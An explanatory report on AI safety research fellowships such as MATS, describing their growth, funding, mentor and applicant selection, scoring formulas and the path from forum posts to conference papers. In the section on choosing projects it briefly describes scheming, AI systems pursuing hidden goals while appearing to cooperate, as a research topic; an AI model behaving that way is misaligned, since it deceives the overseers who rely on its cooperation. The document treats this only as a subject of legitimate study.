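# How research fellowships such as MATS turn forum ideas into conference papers

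## What the fellowships are and how they grew

An AI safety research fellowship is a two-to-five-month program, usually funded, in which someone new to the field carries out a research project under an experienced mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most of these programs focus on alignment, the branch of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. MATS, the largest of the full-time fellowships, began in late 2021 and had 631 alumni by the summer of 2026, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. Many mentors first set out their research directions in online posts, and some of the resulting projects become papers at machine learning conferences.

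### Posts, preprints and papers

A forum post is an essay or research note on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, three public sites where readers vote and comment. Posts are not peer reviewed before they appear, and any criticism comes afterwards in the comments. The author needs an argument or a result that other people find interesting, but the work can be unfinished. A post may offer a hunch, report a weekend's experiment or ask for help.

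A preprint is a complete paper that its authors put online, usually on the free archive arXiv, before peer review or without it. The archive's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not judge whether it is correct. By convention, readers also expect a survey of related work, a description of the methods detailed enough for others to repeat them, and, in machine learning, experiments that compare the new method with simpler ones.

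Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. Workshops are smaller events on narrow subjects, held alongside these conferences. A workshop paper is often only four to nine pages long, a few reviewers read it, and the organizers welcome promising work in progress. Most workshops let authors submit the same work elsewhere later. A main-track paper has to pass the conference's full review, which takes several months. The authors submit an anonymous manuscript by a fixed deadline, three or more reviewers criticize it, the authors reply in writing (often with new experiments), and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. The large conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third of submissions. "A paper at NeurIPS" can mean either kind of paper, and the two are quite different achievements, so counts of fellows' papers are hard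 to interpret unless they list workshop and main-track papers separately.

### Why the work began on forums

Alignment research developed on forums largely because early researchers had little work that a conference would accept. In the years after LessWrong opened in 2009, few people worked on alignment, and many of them were outside universities, at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued from first principles about machines that nobody had built yet, while machine learning reviewers wanted measurements. A forum post also reached most of the people who cared about the problem within a day or two. In 2018 these researchers got their own site, the Alignment Forum, which anyone can read but where only approved members can post directly.

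The arrangement worked well for people who already knew one another but was much less useful to beginners. In most sciences, a newcomer learns to write papers from a PhD supervisor, who suggests a problem of manageable size, knows what reviewers will object to, pays for equipment and adds a familiar name to the manuscript. Few professors supervised alignment work in 2021. Someone who had finished an online reading group could write posts and hope for comments, but had no ordinary way to progress to writing a paper.

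For *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues asked that summer's fellows what they would otherwise have done, allowing more than one answer. Half might have done research on their own, 46% might have studied independently, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Only 13 of the 60 fellows said they would probably have done research under a mentor, and ten of those were students. These answers are guesses by people who had already taken a place at MATS, so they are weak evidence of what applicants in general could have found. Fewer than a quarter of the cohort had a PhD or were working toward one. At the end of the program, 75% still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. The length of the research phase may help explain this, since it lasted eight weeks and no main-track review finishes in that time.

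### From one mentor to a hundred

MATS participants first wrote forum posts. In autumn 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to human survival, ran a paid six-week trial of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. The organizers used "theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles, as opposed to running experiments. They found candidates through the discussion leaders of an introductory course on AI safety. Participants worked ten hours a week, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. Each participant picked an existing piece of research from Hubinger's list, usually an Alignment Forum post, then restated it more clearly and extended it. The results appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum that December, and Hubinger used them to decide who would go on to two months of original research.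 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, supported this first round with $195,000.

A much bigger round followed in summer 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records a further $1,008,127 for it. MATS's *Summer 2022* page describes it as the first full-scale program, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors, five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The cohort's work still included both forum posts and papers. MATS lists "SolidGoldMagikarp", a forum post about odd strings of text that made GPT models misbehave, and a conventional paper on how small neural networks learn certain mathematical operations. It credits the paper with 144 citations and the post with 18, a respectable number for work that had not been peer reviewed. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* named 17 mentors for the following winter.

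By summer 2023 the organizers had dropped "SERI" and added an ampersand, making it the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, a name that fitted the work better. Rocket and colleagues report that a third of that summer's final projects involved evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network). The trend continued. At the symposium that closed the winter 2026 program, MATS sorted 54 posters by subject, and 40 of them fell under interpretability, oversight and control, evaluations or security. Only six came under "agency", the heading closest to the theory of 2021. Not every poster in the larger groups reported an experiment, but machine learning reviewers know how to judge most of this work, which makes it easier to turn into a conference paper than an argument about hypothetical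 machines.

MATS also became an independent charity, MATS Research, in 2024. Until then it was sponsored by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles money and administration for other projects. The cash donations listed on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page total about $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. A gift made in one year may pay for work in the next, so this increase overstates how fast spending rose. MATS clearly depends on one group of funders. About $20 million of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that year) and Good Ventures, the foundation whose money it mostly directs.

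Funding seems to have limited the program's size more than any shortage of willing mentors. Rocket and colleagues describe MATS as short of funds in summer 2023, when it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows for winter 2024–25, and MATS expected to take 80. Not all willing mentors are good ones, though, and MATS turns many of them down.

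The number of MATS fellows has grown steadily, though not with every cohort. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in its *Summer 2025* cohort, then 87 fellows and just over 50 mentors in winter 2026. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement, that summer's program would be the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, so the ratio of fellows to mentors fell from four in summer 2023 to 1.2 in summer 2026. In the biggest stream (a mentor or group of mentors together with their fellows), dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and several of them may co-mentor one project for an hour or so a week, so the lower ratio does not mean that each fellow now has a senior researcher nearly to themselves.

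### How MATS works now

The summer 2023 program had three parts: a month of remote reading, eight weeks of research, and an extension of about 15 weeks, which accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied. MATS now describes two phases. The main program is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research and ends with a symposium where fellows present their work. The extension adds 6 to 12 months of funding and continued mentorship, and roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for it are accepted. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. Most fellows therefore stay longer than 12 weeks, and someone who begins in June can still be receiving a stipend when conference decisions arrive the following winter.

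MATS ran two cohorts a year until 2026, when it added a third in the autumn. The *Autumn 2026* program lasted ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, and opened two new tracks, one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations. The other five tracks are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and systems security.

The next MATS cohort, Winter 2027, runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, mainly in Berkeley and London. It is the twelfth by MATS's numbering, in which the winter 2026 main program was 9.0. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn, along with housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. The extension pays $7,680 a month. The following cohort is scheduled for June 1 to August 20, and applications open on December 17.

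The name can cause confusion because MATS is also filling a "2027 Winter intake" for a different program, the Residency. The Residency, described in MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, gives up to 30 people a year between 6 and 24 months to pursue their own research agendas, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Residents can consult advisors, but no mentor sets their direction. The job is for people who already have a serious body of work, rather than those trying to get into research.

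### The other programs

AI Safety Camp and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, are remote programs that fit around a job or a degree. *AI Safety Camp 11* invited people to join teams on projects chosen in advance. The camp asks participants for ten hours a week, and its organizers have raised money for stipends, but only for people on low incomes. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 projects, and SPAR's organizers called the round the largest of any AI safety fellowship. The 2025 listing *Mentor* describes SPAR as a volunteer program and requires a midterm and a final report. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so a MATS fellow can supervise beginners at SPAR the following year.

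Pivotal and LASR Labs are full-time programs in London. Pivotal had reached its seventh cohort by early 2026, and Harvard FAS career services lists its terms in *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* describes teams of three or four participants working under a supervisor, and *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* describes a program built entirely around writing and submitting one paper.

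AI companies have entered the field more recently. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and has hired over 35% of the fellows from past cohorts, so its program is also a recruiting channel. It pays $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* notice. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for subjects such as security, reinforcement learning and economics, and names strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September, with desks at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley (OpenAI, 2026). Constellation also has its own mentored fellowship, Astra.

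| Program | Length | Pay | Entry level | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, online, 10 hours a week | Stipends for people on low incomes | Applicants apply to a particular project | Depends on the project; one 2026 team planned a YouTube channel |
| SPAR | 3 months, remote, 5–20 hours a week, with possible extension | None (volunteer) | Early-career people and professionals | Midterm and final reports; a Demo Day |
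| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full-time, London | £6,000–£8,000 in total, plus meals and help with travel and housing | Early-career researchers | A mentored research project |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time, London | Stipend | People aiming to join a technical safety team within a year | An academic-style paper, written and submitted by a team |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, full-time, then an optional 6–12 months | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | No AI safety experience needed | A research plan and a symposium presentation |
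| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, full-time | $3,850 a week, plus benefits | No PhD, machine learning experience or papers needed | A public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Research ability over credentials | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

Anthropic's stipend is more than two and a half times what MATS pays in cash, although MATS's free housing in Berkeley or London makes up part of the difference. The last column matters more for anyone who wants to publish. LASR Labs asks every team for a paper, while MATS lets fellows and their mentors decide, and practice varies by stream. In the Anthropic-led stream, fellows often get funding and mentorship after the program to finish their project, and they usually produce a paper as first or joint first author.

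## How mentors and fellows are chosen

Most MATS applicants apply to streams rather than look for someone to supervise a project of their own. MATS tells them that each stream has its own research agenda and methods, and a fellow then works out the details with the mentor. Because MATS chooses the mentors before anyone applies, it has by then settled most of the subjects its fellows could write papers about.

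Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS uses this order because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Funding is another reason, since the number of fellows MATS can afford depends somewhat on how enthusiastic funders are about that round's mentors.

### Choosing the mentors

In winter 2023–24 the MATS executives chose the mentors themselves. They asked how much each candidate's agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and, if it was unusual, whether it was worth exploring in case it changed how the field thinks. They also considered the candidate's experience in research and mentoring, and what the candidate would do without MATS. MATS had about 60 fellows and the field had perhaps 500 technical researchers, so a program that favored one style of research could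 shift the whole field toward it. The executives therefore wanted a diverse set of agendas, so that some might succeed if others failed.

The fellows' research topics that winter were not very diverse, and 52% of their final presentations featured interpretability. Rocket and colleagues announced that MATS would reduce this share and set up an advisory board to help select mentors.

By the following winter MATS had a new procedure, which *MATS mentor selection* calls a "chain of trust". MATS picks advisors, the advisors pick mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their projects. MATS staff oversee every step, but they don't have to be experts in every branch of AI safety. For winter 2024–25 they listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and recruited 12, who came from nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers. The advisors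 rated would-be mentors from 1 to 10, said how many fellows each should have, and declared any conflicts of interest. At least three advisors reviewed every application except one that arrived late. MATS generally accepted people with an average rating of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research.

MATS set these cutoffs partly because it had budgeted for 80 places, far fewer than the would-be mentors had requested. It ended up with 77 fellows. The results differed considerably by subject.

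| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability attracted the most mentor applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate. Only 23% of the fellows had an interpretability mentor. A year earlier, 52% of presentations were on interpretability. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large is probably due partly to MATS's decision to cut back. The interpretability researchers who were turned down could still write papers with their own students or colleagues, or mentor at another program, but they could not write papers with MATS fellows that winter. Good applicants who wanted to work on those researchers'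 ideas at MATS had to choose something else.

The advisors' own interests matter for the same reason. Six of the 12 worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and six on interpretability, but only one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. Advisors mostly rated people in their own areas, and MATS paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. Whether an agent foundations researcher was chosen could therefore depend heavily on one advisor's opinion.

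Readers of *MATS mentor selection* could not at first check any of this, because MATS kept the advisors' names private. One commenter complained that counts of advisors by field did not help anyone audit the process. MATS replied that anonymity produced more honest ratings, as in peer review, but it later named ten advisors, including Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both mentored MATS fellows in winter 2023–24. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves. Even so, some advisors judge which agendas deserve fellows while also wanting fellows for their own, which is hard to avoid in a field this small. For summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor, MATS added five advisors, including Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who work on cooperation between AI systems.

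### What the mentors bring

Many of these agendas began as forum posts, though nobody seems to have published a count. By a rough count, at least nine of the 23 mentors that Rocket and colleagues list for winter 2023–24 had already set out a research program on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Vanessa Kosoy had posted a learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, and Nanda had posted 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability at the end of 2022. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet had co-written a 2023 post proposing "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms in a network during training. The other five are Clifton, Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner, Stephen Casper and David Dalrymple. Nine is a minimum, since it is easy to overlook a post and hard to say exactly when a series of posts becomes an agenda. Other mentors on the list, such as Andy Zou, were known mainly for ordinary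 machine learning papers.

The forums also help with recruitment. In February 2025, Nanda used a LessWrong post to invite MATS applications and describe the research directions he was excited about. Applicants could read what he wanted before deciding whether to apply.

Pranjal Garg, who had spent several months applying for AI safety positions, collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly, and labeled each with its research themes. Garg published the results on December 2, 2026, as *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg treats each listing as a senior researcher's bet on what newcomers should work on.

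This count compares unequal units, since a MATS stream may take several fellows and produce several papers, while a SPAR listing describes one project. Themes also overlap. SPAR lists one spring 2026 project, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Projects can also change or never find a suitable fellow, so the lists are a better guide to what mentors want than to what fellows publish.

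The mentors in Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offer to supervise specific topics. A mentor from Redwood Research offers tests of AI control in more complicated settings, one from Google DeepMind offers work on whether models' explanations are faithful, and one from the Centre for Future Generations offers work on strategies for middle-sized powers. An applicant with an entirely different idea would have to persuade one of the mentors to take it on.

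### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

In winter 2023–24, mentors did most of the selecting. Rocket and colleagues report that 429 people applied and 15% got in, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Many mentors set applicants difficult questions and tasks. MATS defended the difficulty by saying that mentors' time was scarce, and said it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

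By summer 2026 there were five times as many applicants, and MATS reviewed applications centrally before passing any to the streams. The fullest account of that round is MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026, which was written to improve selection for autumn 2026. It uses MATS's own data: anonymized applications, mentors' ratings and publication records from five cohorts. It is a working document, and some of its figures are inconsistent with one another, so small differences in them are weak evidence.

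The round had three stages. In the first, applicants filled out a form describing their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. MATS had shortened the form so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. A large language model then screened out people who clearly fell short. In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against a set of criteria. In the third, those who did well applied to particular streams, which could set work tests or hold interviews before ranking the people they wanted.

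MATS started with about 2,200 applicants, sent about 600 to the last stage and made about 120 offers, according to the analysis's summary. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a more detailed count of 2,203 applicants, of whom 1,991 passed the first screen, 804 reached the last stage, 189 were ranked by streams and 126 received offers. Part of the gap between 600 and 804 may come from the more than 100 applicants MATS added to the last stage even though their scores would not have got them in. On either count, the LLM's grades rejected more applicants than any human reviewer did.

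An offer rate of 5.7% is typical for this kind of program. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites estimates of 3–10% for selective full-time programs, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

For applicants to the empirical track, who made up about three-quarters of the total, the second stage produced a single score. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

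score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they are interested in, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

For example, a hypothetical neuroscientist who has published good work on brain recordings applies to an interpretability stream. Out of 10, the LLM gives her 8 for research skills, 6 for machine learning engineering, 9 for software engineering, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Her weighted marks for machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics give a technical execution score of 3.0 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 6.7. If the LLM classifies her experience as adjacent, her research mark falls from 8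 to 6.8. Her overall score, which combines the weighted marks for research, technical execution and soft skills, is then 3.4 + 2.345 + 1.05, or about 6.8.

She would have scored 7.4 with directly relevant experience and 5.8 with distant experience. Full marks for technical execution would raise the distant score only to 6.95, which is still below 7.4. MATS's choice of mentors therefore affects who gets in as well as what they work on. A researcher whose experience suits a subject that no mentor covers is at a large disadvantage.

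MATS uses the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well the score predicts which applicants mentors want. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom no stream ranked, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. For all empirical applicants it was 0.82, but much of that is circular because a low score kept people from reaching the streams. Among those who reached the last stage it was 0.68, which is useful but leaves mentors plenty to decide.

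Mentors also look for different things. Those in interpretability streams favored mathematics and relevant research experience, while those in control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, applicants with higher marks for soft skills were slightly less likely to be selected. One formula has to serve all these streams, so it must compromise between their mentors' preferences.

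Factors outside the formula also seemed to matter. References from AI safety organizations carried more weight than any other kind, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to several fellowships with references from a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had supervised research unrelated to safety. Applicants whose writing was flagged by an AI detector also did worse, and the analysis recommends that MATS state its policy on AI use more clearly.

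The matching went fairly well for those who got in. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 61% joined one of their top three streams, including 37% who joined their first choice. 17% joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list.

### What an application predicts

Streams' rankings show only whom mentors wanted, but MATS has also compared applications with later outcomes. The best-known test in the process is CodeSignal, a commercial test of general programming ability that MATS began using in winter 2023–24. Across three cohorts it predicted admission quite well, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but MATS found almost no correlation between fellows' scores and the ratings mentors later gave them. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

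That may go too far, because the comparison covers only people who got in, most of whom could already program well. In winter 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, and a test cannot distinguish between people who all have full marks. Anyone admitted with a low score presumably had some compensating strength, which would hide a real benefit of coding skill. The finding is good evidence against using the test to choose between strong candidates, but much weaker evidence that MATS could admit people who program badly. MATS still included coding tests among its possible evaluations for autumn 2026.

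The rest of the application predicts mentors' ratings only a little better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education, experience and, where they existed, reviewers' marks. These accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. (The text gives less than 25% for every cohort, which doesn't match the table.) The analysis included only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, and a model with several inputs will fit some of the noise in a group that small, so the true figures are probably lower. The ratings are also imperfect because mentors who like a fellow tend to give high marks for everything. A poor match with a mentor or an unlucky choice of project could easily matter more than anything on the application.

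Publication looks somewhat easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a fellow who published a higher predicted probability than one who did not. These results are in-sample, meaning that MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it, which makes the model look more accurate than it would on new fellows. The groups were also small, at 21 to 87 fellows, and the 95% confidence interval for summer 2025 runs from 0.56 (barely useful) to 0.97 (nearly perfect).

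MATS assigned each fellow to the last phase they attended, so for the three older cohorts these models cover only people who left after the main program. They omit fellows who stayed for the extension and had more time to finish a paper. Fellows in the winter 2026 group had had only a few months to publish anything.

In the two most recent cohorts, the most useful predictor was the mark reviewers gave an applicant's publication record. People who have published before tend to publish again, so some of the papers by MATS fellows reflect whom MATS admits as well as what it teaches them, and some of these fellows might have written papers without the program.

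## From a mentor's direction to a submitted paper

A new MATS fellow has a mentor and a general subject but usually no project. MATS told applicants in January 2026 that most fellows settle the scope of their project with their mentor during the first weeks. Fellows then write a research plan, run experiments and present their work at a symposium. About three-quarters go on to the extension, and many don't write their paper until then.

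### From a direction to a question

How much choice a fellow has depends on the stream. In MATS's list for autumn 2026, two mentors who study scheming (AI systems that pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) said they would set the general direction. They referred applicants to a post describing it, but said they could not yet specify the exact project. The mentor of a cybersecurity stream assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor offers a short list of projects, while another lets the fellow propose almost anything useful and feasible. At the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, mentor and fellow choose projects together, and most fellows work on several.

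A mentor's direction still leaves a fellow a lot to decide. For example, the mentors working on scheming suggest measuring how far a model tries to satisfy whoever is overseeing it instead of doing what its developers intended. Before running any experiments, a fellow has to pick the models and tasks, and work out what result would distinguish a scheming model from one that misunderstood its instructions. In winter 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, mentors most often influenced what fellows worked on without deciding it outright, though some assigned topics or handed out a list.

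The less satisfied fellows whom Rocket and colleagues quote mostly wanted more guidance. One felt the direction was too open-ended and worked largely alone. Another had a mentor who knew the project only in outline, which gave the fellow intellectual freedom but left them wanting more help.

Some streams include a short trial to catch bad projects early. In the Anthropic-led stream, both mentors and fellows can pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, and they receive assignments in the second week. Whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say over its milestones. A week is long enough to discover that a dataset is unusable or that a model can't do the task at all, but rarely long enough to find out whether the result will interest anyone.

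### Nanda's training phase

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses a much longer trial that selects people as well as projects. Rocket and colleagues describe the version that ran online from November 20 to December 22, 2023. Nanda accepted 30 people, who spent the first three weeks watching him do research, attending lectures, discussing papers and programming in pairs. They spent the rest of the phase on a research sprint, also in pairs. Nanda selected people based mainly on their sprint work, and ten went on to the main program. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects there, so they arrived in Berkeley in January with a partner, a question and some first results, while fellows in other streams were still choosing.

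*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* describes a similar process for the winter 2026 cohort. Applicants first spent 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned. About 32 would enter a five-week exploration phase, which again ended with a two-week sprint. About eight would continue to the main program, where each pair would get an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week while writing a paper.

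Nanda argues that this short time is enough for what a supervisor mainly provides, which is judgment about which problem to choose, when to give up on it, and what experiment would rule out a rival explanation. Fellows can do the coding themselves, but they lack this judgment. It takes years to acquire because feedback is slow, but an experienced researcher can apply it in minutes.

A sprint resembles research more closely than a programming test does, and the people Nanda turns down can benefit from it too. In the summer 2025 round, he helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprint projects, about as many people as he took into the main program. Five of those he turned down, possibly including some of the same people, found a different MATS mentor through the exploration phase. But a sprint takes time and puts participants under pressure, since they know that only about a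 quarter of them will get in. It also probably favors questions that produce visible results within two weeks. That suits interpretability, where a single experiment can take an afternoon, better than theory or large training runs.

### The research plan

About halfway through the main program, every fellow submits a research plan. In *Research Plan*, its instructions for summer 2024, MATS asked for two to five pages and estimated that writing the plan would take five to eight hours. Fellows had to describe a way advanced AI might cause serious harm, explain how their project could reduce that risk, and list their planned experiments and outputs. Teams could submit a joint plan. MATS modeled the plan on a good application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, because many fellows would soon need to write such an application.

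The grading reflected this purpose. Out of 100 points, 20 were for the account of the risk, 40 for the argument that the project would help, and 40 for the planned work, which graders judged on whether the activities were specific, realistic and scheduled. There were no separate points for comparing the project with earlier papers or for choosing good baselines (the simpler methods that a new method has to beat), although conference reviewers care a lot about both. A fellow could therefore get a high grade for a project that would struggle in conference review, or a mediocre grade for a publishable experiment with a weak argument about catastrophe.

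In winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the fellows' plans, and the median mark was 76. The grades sometimes influenced who got an extension, but MATS told the following cohort that the mentor's opinion mattered most. Fellows could depart from their plans as the work developed.

MATS later checked whether fellows whose plans received higher grades went on to publish more. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are MATS's names for two versions of the plan) compares the grades with publication records for three cohorts. It uses rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A value of +1 would mean that ranking fellows by grade and by number of publications gave the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings had no consistent relationship.

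| Cohort | Fellows | Grade and having any paper | Grade and number of papers | Grade and mentor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.23 |
| Summer 2025 | 100 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.11 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.06 |

The comparison with mentors' ratings covers slightly fewer fellows. In its summary, MATS describes the correlations with publication as modest but "generally positive". Four of the six are above zero, but all six are so small that the grades were almost useless for predicting who would publish. In groups of this size, chance often produces a correlation of 0.1 in either direction. The average correlation, weighted by cohort size, is about +0.02 for having any paper and +0.01 for the number of papers.

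The winter 2026 figures deserve the least weight because those fellows had little time to publish. The two older cohorts had more time, and their results are no better. Three cohorts are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one is very unlikely.

If the later grading schemes resembled the 2024 one, they mostly rewarded an argument about risk, so the result isn't very surprising. MATS suggests a similar explanation, and also that the result could be noise. It recommends keeping the plans because they make fellows think a project through, but using mentors' ratings to judge how well fellows did. The correlation between the plans' grades and those ratings has fallen from one cohort to the next, and was lowest for the most ambitious version of the plan.

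### Running the experiments

Fellows do most of the experimental work themselves. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor, and the mean was three. For autumn 2026, MATS told fellows to expect at least an hour a week of meetings, plus messages. Some mentors offer more, and the Alignment Research Center says two or three hours are not uncommon there.

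With so little contact, a fellow can spend days on an experiment that a mentor would have quickly rejected. MATS's retrospective on the 2024 extension found that fellows had more trouble with research methods and particular details of machine learning software than with basic programming. They often had to work out the software details by trial and error. In one case, new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's research, but nobody introduced them to that person at the start.

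Experiments on language models also cost money, because fellows have to rent processors or pay companies for access to their models. MATS raised its computing budgets sharply during 2026. It first advertised $12,000 for the 12-week summer program, or $1,000 a week. For autumn, it offered $8,000 a month, or about $1,850 a week. For winter 2027, it is offering up to $16,000 a month (roughly $3,700 a week) in technical tracks and up to $8,000 a month in the others.

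A technical fellow's limit has nearly quadrupled in three cohorts and is now two and a half times the cash stipend. These limits don't show how much a typical project actually spends. A larger budget lets a fellow test more models or repeat an experiment enough times to trust the result, but it doesn't help if the experiments were badly designed.

### What research managers do

Mentors supervise the science, and research managers help with most of the rest. The research manager's job grew out of an optional coaching service called Scholar Support, whose staff met fellows but not usually their mentors. In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different arrangement with the fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. A staff member met each fellow every week to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then sent Perez a weekly summary. Perez said the summaries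 provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS extended the system to most streams that winter.

A former research manager in London describes the work in *About my Job*. The manager met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, which came in bursts. The manager helped fellows set weekly goals, prepare for meetings with their mentors and plan for milestones. The manager also commented on draft papers, helped with job and grant applications, and passed notes to mentors after removing anything sensitive. Deep technical knowledge was often unnecessary, because asking fellows about their priorities and uncertainties could be useful.

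The same manager found it harder to criticize fellows than to support them. Too much encouragement and too little challenge early in a project can lead a fellow to run experiments that reveal nothing. *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, by another research manager, separates the two roles more sharply. It describes a mentor who by default meets the fellow for 30 minutes a week and discusses only the research, and a manager who covers everything else, including conflicts with colleagues and poor sleep.

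Rocket and colleagues asked winter 2023–24 participants what this help was worth. Fellows named the grant they would have valued as much as all their meetings with a research manager. Their median answer was $1,000, and the average was $1,711. Mentors gave a median of $3,000 and an average of $5,900. The median fellow and the median mentor each thought they had accomplished 10% more because of research management.

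These are people's guesses about a situation they never experienced, and they aren't very consistent. The median fellow also reported gaining ten productive hours over the ten-week program. At 40 hours a week, that is 2.5% of the time available, a quarter of the reported gain in accomplishment. Better priorities could explain the gap by making each hour more useful, but people are also bad at estimating such things. The answers are reasonable evidence that most participants liked the service, but weak evidence that it produced more papers.

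One experienced fellow saw little use for a research manager beyond help with the research plan, and 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have supported them better in the same amount of time. Among mentors who had worked with a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager would benefit from more research experience.

### The symposium and the extension

At the winter 2023–24 symposium, fellows gave ten-minute talks over two days, and the audience gave them a median grade of 86 out of 100. By winter 2026, posters had become the standard format. MATS reports that every fellow contributed to the poster session on March 28 and that several teams also gave short talks based on their research plans. Posters are a good way to get criticism and meet collaborators, but they can present unfinished work, and no one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to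 publish.

Fellows have very little time for research before the symposium. In a ten-week program with a one-week trial, a plan due halfway through and a symposium at the end, they have only four or five weeks between the plan and the presentation. Most presumably start experiments before the plan is due, but they also have to learn the tools, discard ideas that fail and repeat the experiments that seem to work.

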